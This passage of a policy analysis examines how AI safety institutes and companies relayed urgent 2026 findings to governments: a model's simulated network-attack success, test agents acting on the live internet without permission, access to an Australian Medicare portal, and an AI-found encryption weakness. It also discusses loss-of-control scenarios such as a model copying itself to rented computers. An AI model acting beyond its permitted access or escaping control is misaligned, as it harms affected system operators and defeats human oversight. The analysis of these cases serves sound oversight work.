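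The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has worked on similar questions since 2024. Its researcher Tommy Shaffer Shane proposed that the science ministry, DSIT, start building a system to collect and respond to reports of AI incidents. The system could begin with the most urgent gap and eventually gather reports from every British regulator. It should also coordinate responses to major incidents when speed is critical, according to ITPro's *Concern over AI harms prompts calls for UK incident reporting system*. The government has since abolished DSIT, so another part of government would have to take up the proposal.

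In September 2025 the think tank published a report on emergencies. According to Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, it concluded that the British government lacked the powers it would need to intervene in a crisis. In the hospital case, a prime minister without such powers could only telephone the developer and ask for a delay. The developer might well agree, but an early warning is more useful to a prime minister who can also order the delay.

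The newer proposals mostly extend these ideas. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) adapts O'Brien's three roles to models that companies use internally, sometimes long before release. The British institute and similar bodies would be the coordinators. Each report would describe where the company uses the model, the evidence for its abilities and the security around it. Officials would have plans ready for steps such as disconnecting the model from networks, and would take extreme cases to the national security council. The institutes would then have a formal role in passing on warnings, in addition to their testing.

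*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) focuses on cases in which people can no longer control an AI system. Chatham House (2026) urges states and companies to prepare for an AI crisis because international coordination has so far failed. It argues that a purely improvised response would probably take too long, so governments should have tools ready and use existing channels between technical experts and policymakers.

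Mengesha and colleagues propose a way of planning rather than a route. They are sceptical of preparing for the most likely disaster. Influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and planners did not foresee that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. The researchers would instead write a wide range of AI scenarios and ask what a government must be able to do in each. For example, if an unreleased model copied itself to rented computers, who would notice, which agency would be responsible, and what legal powers would it need to shut the model down?

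In a small trial, researchers rated 13 of 65 government capabilities. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every strategy they tried. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable, so a gap in any one of them could ruin the whole response. At most two people rated each capability, and the researchers treat the results as an illustration. But the trial supports the case for defining the route early, since officials would need to mobilise quickly in most of the scenarios.

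### False alarms, leaks and overload

If testers must call before they are certain, some calls will be false alarms. Tests go wrong for ordinary reasons, such as the configuration mistake on the Zero Energy network. After two or three false alarms, a prime minister's office may stop taking the calls seriously. A prime minister might also act on a wrong result, for instance by pressing a company to cancel a release.

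These drawbacks are real but manageable. The caller can say how sure the institute is and when the next test will finish, and the prime minister can wait for the result. Drills would teach both sides what an uncertain finding sounds like. An early call with caveats serves two aims that, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), follow from uncertainty about AI's dangers: better awareness among policymakers and a speedy response.

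Leaks could do more lasting harm to an institute. British and American institutes depend on AI companies for voluntary access, and O'Brien and colleagues found that those companies worry governments will not keep their secrets. The researchers recommend leaving a model's design, training data and training methods out of the reports, and protecting trade secrets from freedom of information requests. A warning to a head of government could contain even less. A prime minister would need to know, for example, that a model took over a hospital network in four runs out of ten, but not how it got in.

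Overload is mainly a problem for systems that take reports from everyone. O'Brien and colleagues expected their coordinator to receive between 100 and 1,000 reports a year, and estimated that it would need 15 staff and about $8 million annually. They feared that a vague law would lead companies to report too much, since a company that reports everything cannot be penalized for failing to report. They proposed sorting reports into a few levels of urgency, as CISA does with software flaws, and sending only the most serious to the most senior officials.

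An institute's own findings would be far fewer. Even if one in ten of the about 40 evaluations the US centre had completed by May 2026 had led to a call, the White House would have received about four calls.

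## Four urgent cases of 2026 and how they reached governments

Companies knew first about three of the four urgent cases below and decided when to tell a government. A government institute discovered the other, in July, because its own tests had gone wrong. The British and American rules published by then set no deadline for informing a head of government of such cases, and it is difficult to establish when any head of government was told.

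### Claude Mythos Preview, April

Anthropic built Claude Mythos Preview, so it was the first to learn what the model could do. In April 2026 it kept the model from the public and launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected security researchers and organisations early access. After weeks of work with government, industry and open-source software partners, Anthropic expanded the programme to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Defense One (2026). The organisations included operators of critical infrastructure, who could look for weaknesses in their own systems before an attacker did.

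The British institute gave its government an independent measurement. It ran Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step network attack, and the model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts.

A minister could easily misread three successes in ten attempts, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, five attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success. The true rate could also plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, since there were only ten attempts. An official briefing the minister would have had to explain both points, and that a simulation may be easier than a real network.

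In April the formal route to the Prime Minister still ran through DSIT, the science ministry. Jade Leung, who then worked for both the institute and the Prime Minister, could have explained the result in Downing Street herself, but her appointment did not require her to.

The main American rule was also still in force. Until Trump withdrew Biden's memorandum in June, agencies that tested models had to send their results to the US centre within 30 days. The NSA's red teams had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing. If they tested the model's abilities, the centre should have received their results. But the centre lost its director that month, which would have made it harder for staff to follow up a missing report.

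The NSA's red teams then lost access to Mythos because their authority to use it had come through Glasswing, Defense One reported in June, relaying a post by The Economist that cited an official. The agency had therefore depended on a company's programme to use one of the most important models, and Trump chose it that same month to judge models' hacking abilities. By late August its deputy director wanted access to "all" models, but he did not say which companies had joined the government's voluntary testing programme (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

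Other governments heard at different times and through different bodies. Canada confirmed in June that it had access through its cyber agency. That month, the Five Eyes intelligence partners issued a joint warning about frontier AI models, about two months after Anthropic launched Glasswing. Ministers and central banks could start responding without a call from an institute because Anthropic had made the model's existence public. If the company had said nothing, they would have depended on the few people who had tested the model to tell them.

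### Test agents on the live internet, July

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents in the British institute's own tests acted on the live internet without permission. They took 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. The incident became public on 4 and 5 August, a week after the last run.

This finding differed from the Mythos result because the institute had not only learned something about how agents behave but had also let them affect systems outside the test. The people who ran those systems, the developers of the models, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the minister who would have to answer for the institute in Parliament all had an immediate interest in knowing.

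It is harder to establish what happened inside the government that week. Under its founding paper, the institute was to share findings "appropriately", but the paper set no deadline, named no recipient and had no separate provision for accidents during testing. Leaving the director to decide when to report and to whom is riskier after such an accident, because he has to report a failure of his own organisation.

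The runs also began at an unusually bad time, three days after the government announced that it would abolish DSIT and move the institute to the Cabinet Office. The post of Technology Secretary was disappearing, so a tester who wanted to warn a minister that weekend could reasonably have been unsure which one to contact. The press did not report Henry de Zoete's appointment as director until August.

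Leung was still the Prime Minister's adviser, so Burnham could have heard from her within hours. But neither the public dates nor the published rules show that he did.

Publication after a week was fairly quick and gave other testers a chance to check their own safeguards, but it would have been too slow as the only warning to someone whose system an agent had touched. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, did not promise procedures for such incidents until October, more than two months after the incident with the institute's agents had shown the need for them.

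### The Australian Medicare portal, June to September

The third case concerns access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI knew about it in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after it happened.

The more important delay is the one after the company found out, since it could not have reported any earlier. That delay was between ten and 40 days, depending on the day in August. A company may need some of that time to check its records and work out what happened, because a wrong report could send a government looking for a breach in the wrong place, but it can make a first call before it does this. One proposal for an incident regime would give developers 24 hours to notify an agency and let them add details later.

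The published American rules would not have helped Australia much. Trump's June order on AI did not require developers to tell a foreign government about an incident on that government's systems. The Super Intelligence Force warned companies against "delayed notification" only after OpenAI had made its report, and the warning set no deadline.

It is not clear that Australia's AI safety institute played any part. It was badly placed to make the discovery, because an institute that tests models does not normally monitor traffic on a health portal. OpenAI or the Australian government would have had to tell it. Its staff could then have done what the portal's operators could not, such as judge whether the same thing was likely to happen on other government sites.

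The dates also don't establish when the Australian Prime Minister or the responsible ministers heard about the case. If OpenAI's report was the government's first notice, none of them could have known before 10 September. From that day on, how soon they heard depended on the government's internal procedures rather than on OpenAI.

Canada had a related problem with OpenAI, which had not told the police that it had banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker from ChatGPT. The two events are otherwise very different, but in both a foreign company held information that a government wanted and decided for itself whether and when to share it.

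### The cryptography warning, December

On 2 December 2026 the NSA warned that AI companies had discovered weaknesses in encryption that people already use. Encryption scrambles data so only someone with the right key can read it. It protects messages, bank payments and military secrets, and related methods prove that a website or software update is genuine.

Officials did not disclose which methods had a weakness or how serious it was. They urged organisations to move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer family of methods designed to resist quantum computers, which could one day break much of today's encryption.

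| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June | Trump signs an order to speed up the government's move to post-quantum cryptography |
| Mid-November | OpenAI reportedly tells its researchers to stop using its AI on problems that could break encryption |
| Some weeks before 3 December | The NSA reportedly asks OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research |
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes separate research on possible attacks against post-quantum methods |
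| 2 December | The NSA issues its warning, and three US bodies issue a calmer joint statement |
| Late on 2 December, US time | Eight technology companies support the call to upgrade |
| 3 December | The NCSC confirms the discovery, and the White House repeats the calmer assessment |

#### Who knew before the public

The companies told the US government about their findings privately. An American official refused to name them to the Wall Street Journal, whose article the Hindustan Times carried as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The Financial Times attributed the findings to OpenAI and Anthropic. Two of its sources said the findings did not compromise RSA-2048, a standard that protects websites, online banking and email. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarised that article and two others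 that rely largely on unnamed sources.

The Information reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told researchers in mid-November to keep the company's models away from mathematics that might defeat encryption, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". If the report is right, OpenAI saw the danger at least two weeks before the public warning.

The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt their work on the subject and leave any further research to a small team in close contact with the agency. Faisal noted that neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied this. The Times also reported that the NSA had itself spent months using AI to test cryptographic standards. Its staff may therefore have understood the companies' findings quickly.

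Some companies also knew about the discovery early, though they may not have made it themselves. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, wrote that "we were briefed on something" and that he could not yet give all the details, according to Reuters' *US tech firms urge shift to advanced encryption 'as soon as possible'*. Briefing him made sense because Cloudflare can upgrade the encryption of many websites at once. In O'Brien and colleagues' design for a warning system, Cloudflare would be one of the defenders, who should hear before attackers do.

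#### Whether the President and the institutes were in the chain

The NSA, the cyber defence agency CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director signed the joint statement that the NSA published. Sean Cairncross, who runs that office in the White House, presumably knew by 2 December. Someone had probably told Trump before his administration issued the warning, but the statement does not give the date he was told or a rule that required anyone to tell him.

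Neither the US centre nor its parent body, NIST, signed the statement. The centre has testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, so one of them may also have told it. NIST has a larger role in the repair than in the warning, because it published the post-quantum standards that the government wants everyone to adopt. Its cryptographers worked on those standards separately from the centre's AI testing.

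Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, told journalists on 3 December that his agency had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. He called the discovery new and valid, but referred journalists to the NSA for questions about who had made it and why the details were secret, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*.

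Because the NCSC is part of GCHQ, the finding could have reached Burnham through the Foreign Secretary without passing through the AI Security Institute. Burnham was probably more ready to listen after the institute's letter of 29 November than he had been in the summer. Whitehouse's account does not establish whether Burnham or the institute knew of the finding before the public did.

#### A "significant threat" that is not immediate

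The NSA's own warning described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". In the joint statement the same day, the NSA and the two other bodies said recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Reuters could not reconcile the two statements, and the White House and CISA did not answer its messages.

They can both be true. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA also warned that adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. A military plan that must stay secret for 20 years is therefore at risk today even if no one can read it until 2036, while a card payment from this morning is not. The NSA addressed its strongest advice to the operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks, while the joint statement was for everyone. Whitehouse similarly expected the threat to remain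 a matter of national security rather than crime, and said that people generally "should not worry about their bank account security".

But readers had to work this out for themselves, in a week when another discovery was in the news. That Monday, Anthropic had published research on a still-theoretical quantum attack against the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. It had first shown the results to outside cryptographers and the US government. Woollacott (2026) reported in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* that the NCSC responded that organisations should keep to their existing timetables.

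When the NSA issued its warning two days later, many readers could not tell whether it was about the same research. If it had been, it would have been alarming for a different reason, because Anthropic's paper concerned the methods that the NSA wanted people to adopt. An American official told the Journal that the two discoveries were different. Whitehouse confirmed this on the record the next day, adding that the secret discovery was "not in the same ballpark" and concerned other algorithms.

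The technical guidance did not settle the matter either. The NSA told operators to find and remove several methods that it does not approve for sensitive government systems, including some commonly used to secure websites, software and cryptocurrencies. Matishak and Martin noted that the agency did not call any of them broken. The guidance did not change the newer standards that Anthropic had studied.

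Keeping the details secret was reasonable, since a precise description could have helped an attacker. But adding a sentence on 2 December to say that the warning was unrelated to Anthropic's paper would have removed much of the confusion without giving an attacker anything useful. Rumours had already spread online that Anthropic had broken a major cipher, and Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell below $52,000 that week.

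#### What governments did next

Late on 2 December, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle called on organisations to speed up the change, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic, Apple Join Call For Encryption Overhaul On AI Threat* (2026). *Do not ignore this. Do not underestimate it* (Sabin and Olson, 2026) also described this as a joint appeal with the government. The appeal was more urgent than the government's joint statement, although the three agencies had consulted technology companies before writing the statement.

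The next day members of Trump's AI task force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had all signed his voluntary accord on AI. They discussed how to carry out the accord, and the White House said afterwards that officials and companies had "reiterated the government's assessment" that there was no immediate and widespread threat (CNA carried a Reuters summary). The companies agreed to set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor for model safety by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The summary included no deadline for telling the government about the next discovery.

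Neither government publicly announced an emergency timetable. In June Trump had given agencies until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum encryption, with earlier deadlines in 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. The NCSC kept its 2030 target for the highest priorities. Whitehouse said that these dates "aren't optional" and that post-quantum encryption already protected about 70% of British internet traffic. An early warning is more useful when the repair has already begun, because officials can ask people to hurry instead of inventing a plan.

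### How the four routes compare

| | Mythos Preview | Live-internet runs | Medicare portal | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who knew first | Anthropic | The British institute | OpenAI, as far as the known dates show | AI companies |
| Known early recipients | Project Glasswing's members | Not established | The Australian government, on 10 September | The US government, including the NSA |
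| When the head of government knew | Not established | Not established; public by 4 August | Not established | Not established; a White House office knew by 2 December |
| Rule that required a warning | None with a deadline for telling a head of government | None published | Not established | None cited; officials described voluntary disclosure |
| Part an AI safety institute played | The British institute measured the model's ability | The British institute ran the tests | Not established | Not established |

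The companies' decisions mattered more than the institutes' reporting lines in three of these cases. A government could give its institute's director a direct line to the prime minister and still hear about the Medicare portal twelve weeks late. It would also need a rule that gives developers a reporting deadline and a named official to call.

Cyber agencies also played a larger part than the institutes' official role as early warning systems would suggest. The NSA, the NCSC and Canada's Cyber Centre all obtained a model or a secret finding through their own contacts. They have cleared staff, classified networks and long-standing foreign partners, and they can help with the repair. That makes them sensible first contacts for hacking and encryption, but less obvious ones for a model that could help someone design a pathogen.

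Institutes still provided measurements that the cyber agencies might not have. The British institute's test gave a figure for Mythos Preview's ability that did not come from the company that made it. Outsiders had no such figure in the cryptography case, so they had to choose between Prince's "big deal" and the government's reassurance.

None of the four cases fully tests the Friday evening problem, in which an institute has only days to warn the prime minister about an unreleased model. Anthropic had already decided to hold Mythos Preview back. The July runs and the access to the Medicare portal had happened before anyone had to report them, and the companies behind the cryptographic discoveries chose to disclose them.

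The four cases are also a biased sample, because they all became public. The press might never learn of a warning that reached a president within an hour and led to a quiet repair, or of one that an official ignored. The cases therefore cannot show how often urgent findings reach heads of government, or whether secret procedures work better than the published ones.

It is also hard to tell from these cases what difference a faster route would have made. If OpenAI had called the Australian government in August, officials could have started their own checks weeks earlier, but it is unknown whether they would have found anything more. The institutions also changed during the year. Britain moved its institute in July and lost its prime ministerial AI adviser in September, while the US centre went through two directors, so a route that worked in April might have failed by December.

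## Whether an institute should sit close to the head of government

An AI safety institute close to the head of government can raise an alarm quickly, but the people around a leader have strong reasons to soften bad news. A written right to call the leader's staff would give an institute most of that speed wherever it sits. Independence is harder to arrange. In 2026 two officials stood between the US centre's director and the President, yet the White House reportedly forced a director out and stopped the centre's publications.

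### The case for closeness

Every official who handles a finding can delay it, or leave out a caveat when summarising it. When Britain's institute belonged to DSIT, a finding had to pass through four people before it reached the Prime Minister. Those who want an institute to sit close to the head of government conclude that it should have as few people above it as possible.

Sitting close to the head of government can reduce the delay, but so can a rule. In the hospital case, a director who must telephone the prime minister's duty secretary within six hours can do so from a ministry as easily as from Downing Street. Without the rule, a director in Downing Street could still wait until Monday to call. Closeness also does less to preserve a finding's meaning than to speed its delivery, because someone still has to condense it for a busy leader.

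Another argument is that only the centre of government can make several agencies act together. Gold's *‘It feels like early COVID’* (August 2026) describes how the American government treated Anthropic when nobody coordinated its agencies. Early in the year the Defense Secretary declared the company a supply-chain risk because it would not let the armed forces use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Commerce Department later used export controls to make the company withdraw two models. Meanwhile, Anthropic worked closely with the White House. Only the President could have imposed one policy on both departments and the White House.

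But a president can give such orders based on a test result from any agency, so the testers don't have to work for him. White House control may also have cut the US centre off from the rest of government. Gold's sources said the White House told the centre to stay out of meetings between agencies. The Wall Street Journal's sources, in the article that Hindustan Times carried, said the centre could still coordinate with other agencies, so the ban may have been partial or brief. Any such ban defeats the purpose of putting the centre close to the president, because the Treasury can't act on a test result it hasn't seen.

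Supporters also expect closeness to bring security clearances, money and attention. Clearances matter because only the government can properly measure some risks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, gave Gold the example of a model that knows classified information and might leak it. However, the centre is part of NIST and its agreements with developers already allow classified testing, so a technical agency can have cleared staff too.

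The evidence on whether being close to the head of government brings an institute more money is mixed. In November 2026 the Associated Press put the US centre's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's, and FedScoop had reported in July that the US budget was the same as in the two previous years. The British institute grew much larger while it was still part of a ministry, but it had the prime minister's personal interest from the start, and Rishi Sunak's government gave its first chair a direct line to him. A leader's interest therefore seems to matter more than where the institute sits in government. In the United States, Congress also has to approve the money, so White House support helps only if it persuades Congress.

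An institute can lose the head of government's attention when the leader changes. The Los Angeles Times' *White House sidelines 160 National Security Council staffers* (2025) reports that in January 2025 Trump's new national security adviser told about 160 career specialists at the council to work from home while he reviewed the staff. He wanted people who supported the President's agenda. The newspaper warned that their replacements might be less willing to voice concerns. If AI testers had been on the council's staff, they would probably have been sent home too.

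The centre, which was inside NIST, survived the same change of president, but a month later Fortune (2025) reported fears of cuts there. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, said the cuts would severely damage the government's ability to research AI safety.

### The case for distance

The main argument for distance is that officials near a leader can alter or bury unwelcome results. Critics of the centre's new reporting line told the Associated Press they feared officials would do this in deference to the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, hoped that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would do the work.

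The critics have a precedent in the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. In February 2020 one of its senior doctors, Nancy Messonnier, spoke frankly about the coronavirus at a news conference while Trump was still playing it down. Within weeks Trump and other officials had replaced the agency as the main public source of information. The Associated Press' *White House puts political operatives at CDC to try to control info* (October 2020) reported that the White House had also buried the agency's detailed guidelines for reopening. In June it had placed two political appointees with no public health background at the agency's headquarters, though it was unclear how much they changed the agency's work.

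This precedent justifies the fear of political interference but casts doubt on distance as a remedy. The CDC is based in Atlanta, and the health department stands between it and the President, yet the White House intervened anyway, as it reportedly did with the US centre six years later. Distance did give Messonnier the chance to warn the public once, which an adviser in the White House might not have had.

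Developers may also share more with a technical body than with a political office. Gold says much of the industry believes the centre should be the government's natural contact for testing. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the centre could do sophisticated tests and had relationships with the leading companies.

Companies have their own reasons to prefer a body that cannot fine them or delay a release. Their support is good evidence that they will cooperate with the centre, but weak evidence that they would refuse to work with anyone else. Anthropic let the NSA's red teams use Mythos Preview, and the British institute tested the same model while a minister was directly in charge of the institute.

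Companies now also hire their own evaluators. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked the Associated Press what role that leaves for government testing. One reason government testing still has a role is that a company can dismiss an evaluator it pays. A company can also withhold a model from a government institute, but that refusal is harder to keep quiet because it involves a government.

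Published results let outsiders find mistakes and act on what they learn. The Associated Press compared AI testing to that of the US road safety agency, which crashes cars with dummies inside and publishes the data. Sayash Kapoor, who researches AI agent testing, explained that a test that checks only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. If an institute publishes only the final score, outsiders can't notice such a flaw.

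An AI institute has to be more selective about what it publishes than a body that releases crash data, because crash data does not help anyone cause a crash. The institute can publish how often a model succeeded and how the testers counted a success, and leave out the method of attack.

### Placing the institute under a security agency

A government could also put testing under an agency such as the NSA. In May 2026, a technology industry source told Axios that the US Commerce Department and the national security side of government were in a tug-of-war over this (*AI executive action stalled by infighting*, 2026).

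The case for a security agency is that it has skill with real attacks and staff with security clearances. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of the House, argues that private testing organisations lack the clearances and capacity to replace government reviews. On 10 November he and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would require developers to give the NSA access to the most powerful models before release.

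Under the procedure described in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the NSA would have 30 days to examine a model and could extend this by another 30. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. In the hospital case, the testers would have had weeks instead of six days, and an agency that could hold back the model would have had less need to reach the President that weekend.

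The drawback is secrecy. Some officials told Gold that the NSA's rules for sensitive information would complicate testing, and that only the centre had the right staff. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a security matter overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. He wanted the government to explain its decisions publicly.

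A security agency may also take a narrow view of the danger. Gottheimer's bill would have the NSA check whether models help with chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as hacking, although the Energy Department's laboratories and the health agencies know more about such weapons. The NSA is well suited to help with cyber tests, but poorly suited to house an institute that must also study pathogens and models that escape human control.

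### What the House draft would change

A statute could give an institute a firmer position without moving it. The 16 June draft of the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would keep the US centre in NIST and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

| Question | What the draft provides |
|---|---|
| Who appoints the director? | The Commerce Secretary, acting through the under secretary who heads NIST |
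| Who directs the centre? | The same two officials; the director must also consult the White House science office, three departments and the intelligence agencies |
| Who can receive findings directly? | The National Security Council and the White House science office, if the director decides to send them |
| Who reports to Congress? | The Commerce Secretary, once a year, to one committee in each chamber |
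| Who decides on publication? | The director, but information from developers stays secret unless they consent |
| How long would the law last? | Five years |

The most useful provision for an urgent finding is the director's right to submit assessments "directly to the National Security Council". On the Friday evening of the hospital case, the director could write to the council's staff without asking the Secretary. The draft would also include the director in any interagency process on AI policy that the President's office convenes, which would make it harder to shut the centre out of meetings.

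But the director "may" send an assessment and is not required to. The draft sets no trigger, deadline or fallback, so it would restore a channel to the White House without defining a route for urgent findings. The Secretary's yearly report must cover new capabilities that could affect national security, so Congress would learn about trends, but the report might come long after a particular warning.

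Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, argues that a statute would spare each administration from setting up a new agency. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, agreed in January but wanted the centre to concentrate on standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. A statute can therefore make a centre last without guaranteeing that it looks for dangers. The draft does list national security tests among the director's duties, and it lets the Secretary study whether the centre should leave NIST and become a separate agency within the department.

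The draft would also let the Secretary hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal pay rules. Obernolte proposed removing the 15-person limit when the committee approved the bill, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right number, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). By mid-September the bill had not reached the House floor. Obernolte hoped to combine it with others for a vote in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). If the bill does not pass before the new Congress begins in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

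### Protecting the director and the findings

A right to warn the White House is of little use to a director whose superiors can dismiss her for using it. The House draft sets no term of office and does not limit the reasons for dismissal. Senate confirmation would not be enough to protect her. Hindustan Times' *Trump Is Starting to Turn on the People He Handpicked* reports that in August 2025, a month after the Senate confirmed the CDC's director, the White House said it was firing her because she was not aligned with the President.

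A fixed term helps only if the law also restricts dismissal. Directors of the FBI have ten-year terms, but Trump dismissed James Comey in 2017 after less than four years. Britain's chief public auditor also serves for ten years, but can be removed only at the request of both Houses of Parliament. Parliament could give the head of the AI Security Institute similar protection and make the institute a separate corporation like Ofcom. The institute would then lose its place in the Prime Minister's office, so the same act should give its director the right to call the Prime Minister.

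Such protection faces a democratic objection. Brad Todd, a Republican strategist, defended Trump's dismissals by arguing that voters choose one person to lead the executive branch, and that person gets to choose the rest. This argument is strong for officials who make policy, but weaker for someone whose job is to report how often a model broke into a network, because that number doesn't depend on who wins an election.

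A director could also have the right to report to the legislature without going through a minister. A bill to create an AI task force inside the cyber defence agency CISA would require briefings for two congressional committees twice a year, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Reintroduce Bill to Create CISA AI Security Task Force*. If a finding were urgent, the director could tell the committees' leaders that she had sent a warning, without giving them the technical details. They could then ask the minister what he had done about the warning, though they could not stop a release.

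Legislators who receive a warning may leak it or use it against the government, and officials who expect this may put less in writing. Sharing warnings with legislators would be hard to try in Washington in 2027, with Democrats controlling both chambers of Congress and Trump still in the White House, but a private warning to the President alone would also be easiest to suppress there.

A duty to publish after a delay would protect the findings. For example, a law could require an institute to publish each result within 90 days unless a named official gave written reasons for waiting. The 2026 halt to the US centre's publications would then have needed a justification that Congress could examine. The House draft leaves publication to the director's judgement. It also leaves unclear whether a test score counts as the developer's information, which could give companies a veto over publication.

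Ninety days may be too short for a weakness that takes years to repair, such as a flaw in widely used encryption. In such cases the institute could publish only the date on which it sent a warning. It could also announce in advance which kinds of result it will publish. Under a Republican bill, a board set up to investigate major cyber incidents would similarly have to publish its criteria for choosing cases, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*.

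### A laboratory outside the civil service

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes moving much of the technical work out of government. The Commerce Department would sponsor a federally funded research and development centre. Such a centre is a laboratory that an outside organisation runs for a government agency, as Caltech runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA.

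The proposal's main aim is to recruit better researchers. People who join AI companies straight from a doctorate often earn twice the pay limit for most government staff, and senior researchers earn at least five times as much. The laboratory could pay more than the civil service and let its staff publish. A version with dozens of researchers might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For a larger one, the proposal points to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million.

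The sponsor would ideally decide what the laboratory studies and let the researchers decide how to study it. This would make it harder for officials to interfere with a test, though the department could still cut the laboratory's funding or choose another operator. The Energy Department tightened its oversight of its laboratories after concerns about how it managed them, and the tighter oversight led to complaints of micromanagement.

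The laboratory would add a step to the reporting of urgent findings. An enlarged US centre would oversee it, so a result might pass from the laboratory to the centre, then to NIST and the Commerce Secretary. Under the proposal, the laboratory would respond rapidly to urgent security concerns, and its contract could include a right to call the White House. The laboratory would not help soon, because recent centres of this kind took about 18 months to set up.

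Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic member of the House, would go further and create a new authority to license AI companies and manage federal testing, though her plan is still only a framework. Fees from the companies would fund the authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). That would make the authority less dependent on yearly budgets but tie its income to the industry it tests.

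Anthropic has drafted a bill that relies less on reaching the President. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that outside evaluators would have to report certain imminent risks to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge to halt the model, but only if there were a near-term risk that it would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. No other federal agency could suspend a model.

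Involving a judge would protect companies from a president who wanted to punish them, and Anthropic has reason to value that protection after its year in Washington. But involving a judge would also slow the response. In the hospital case, an evaluator who used the full 72 hours would report on Monday evening, leaving the department less than three days to persuade a judge before the release on Thursday.
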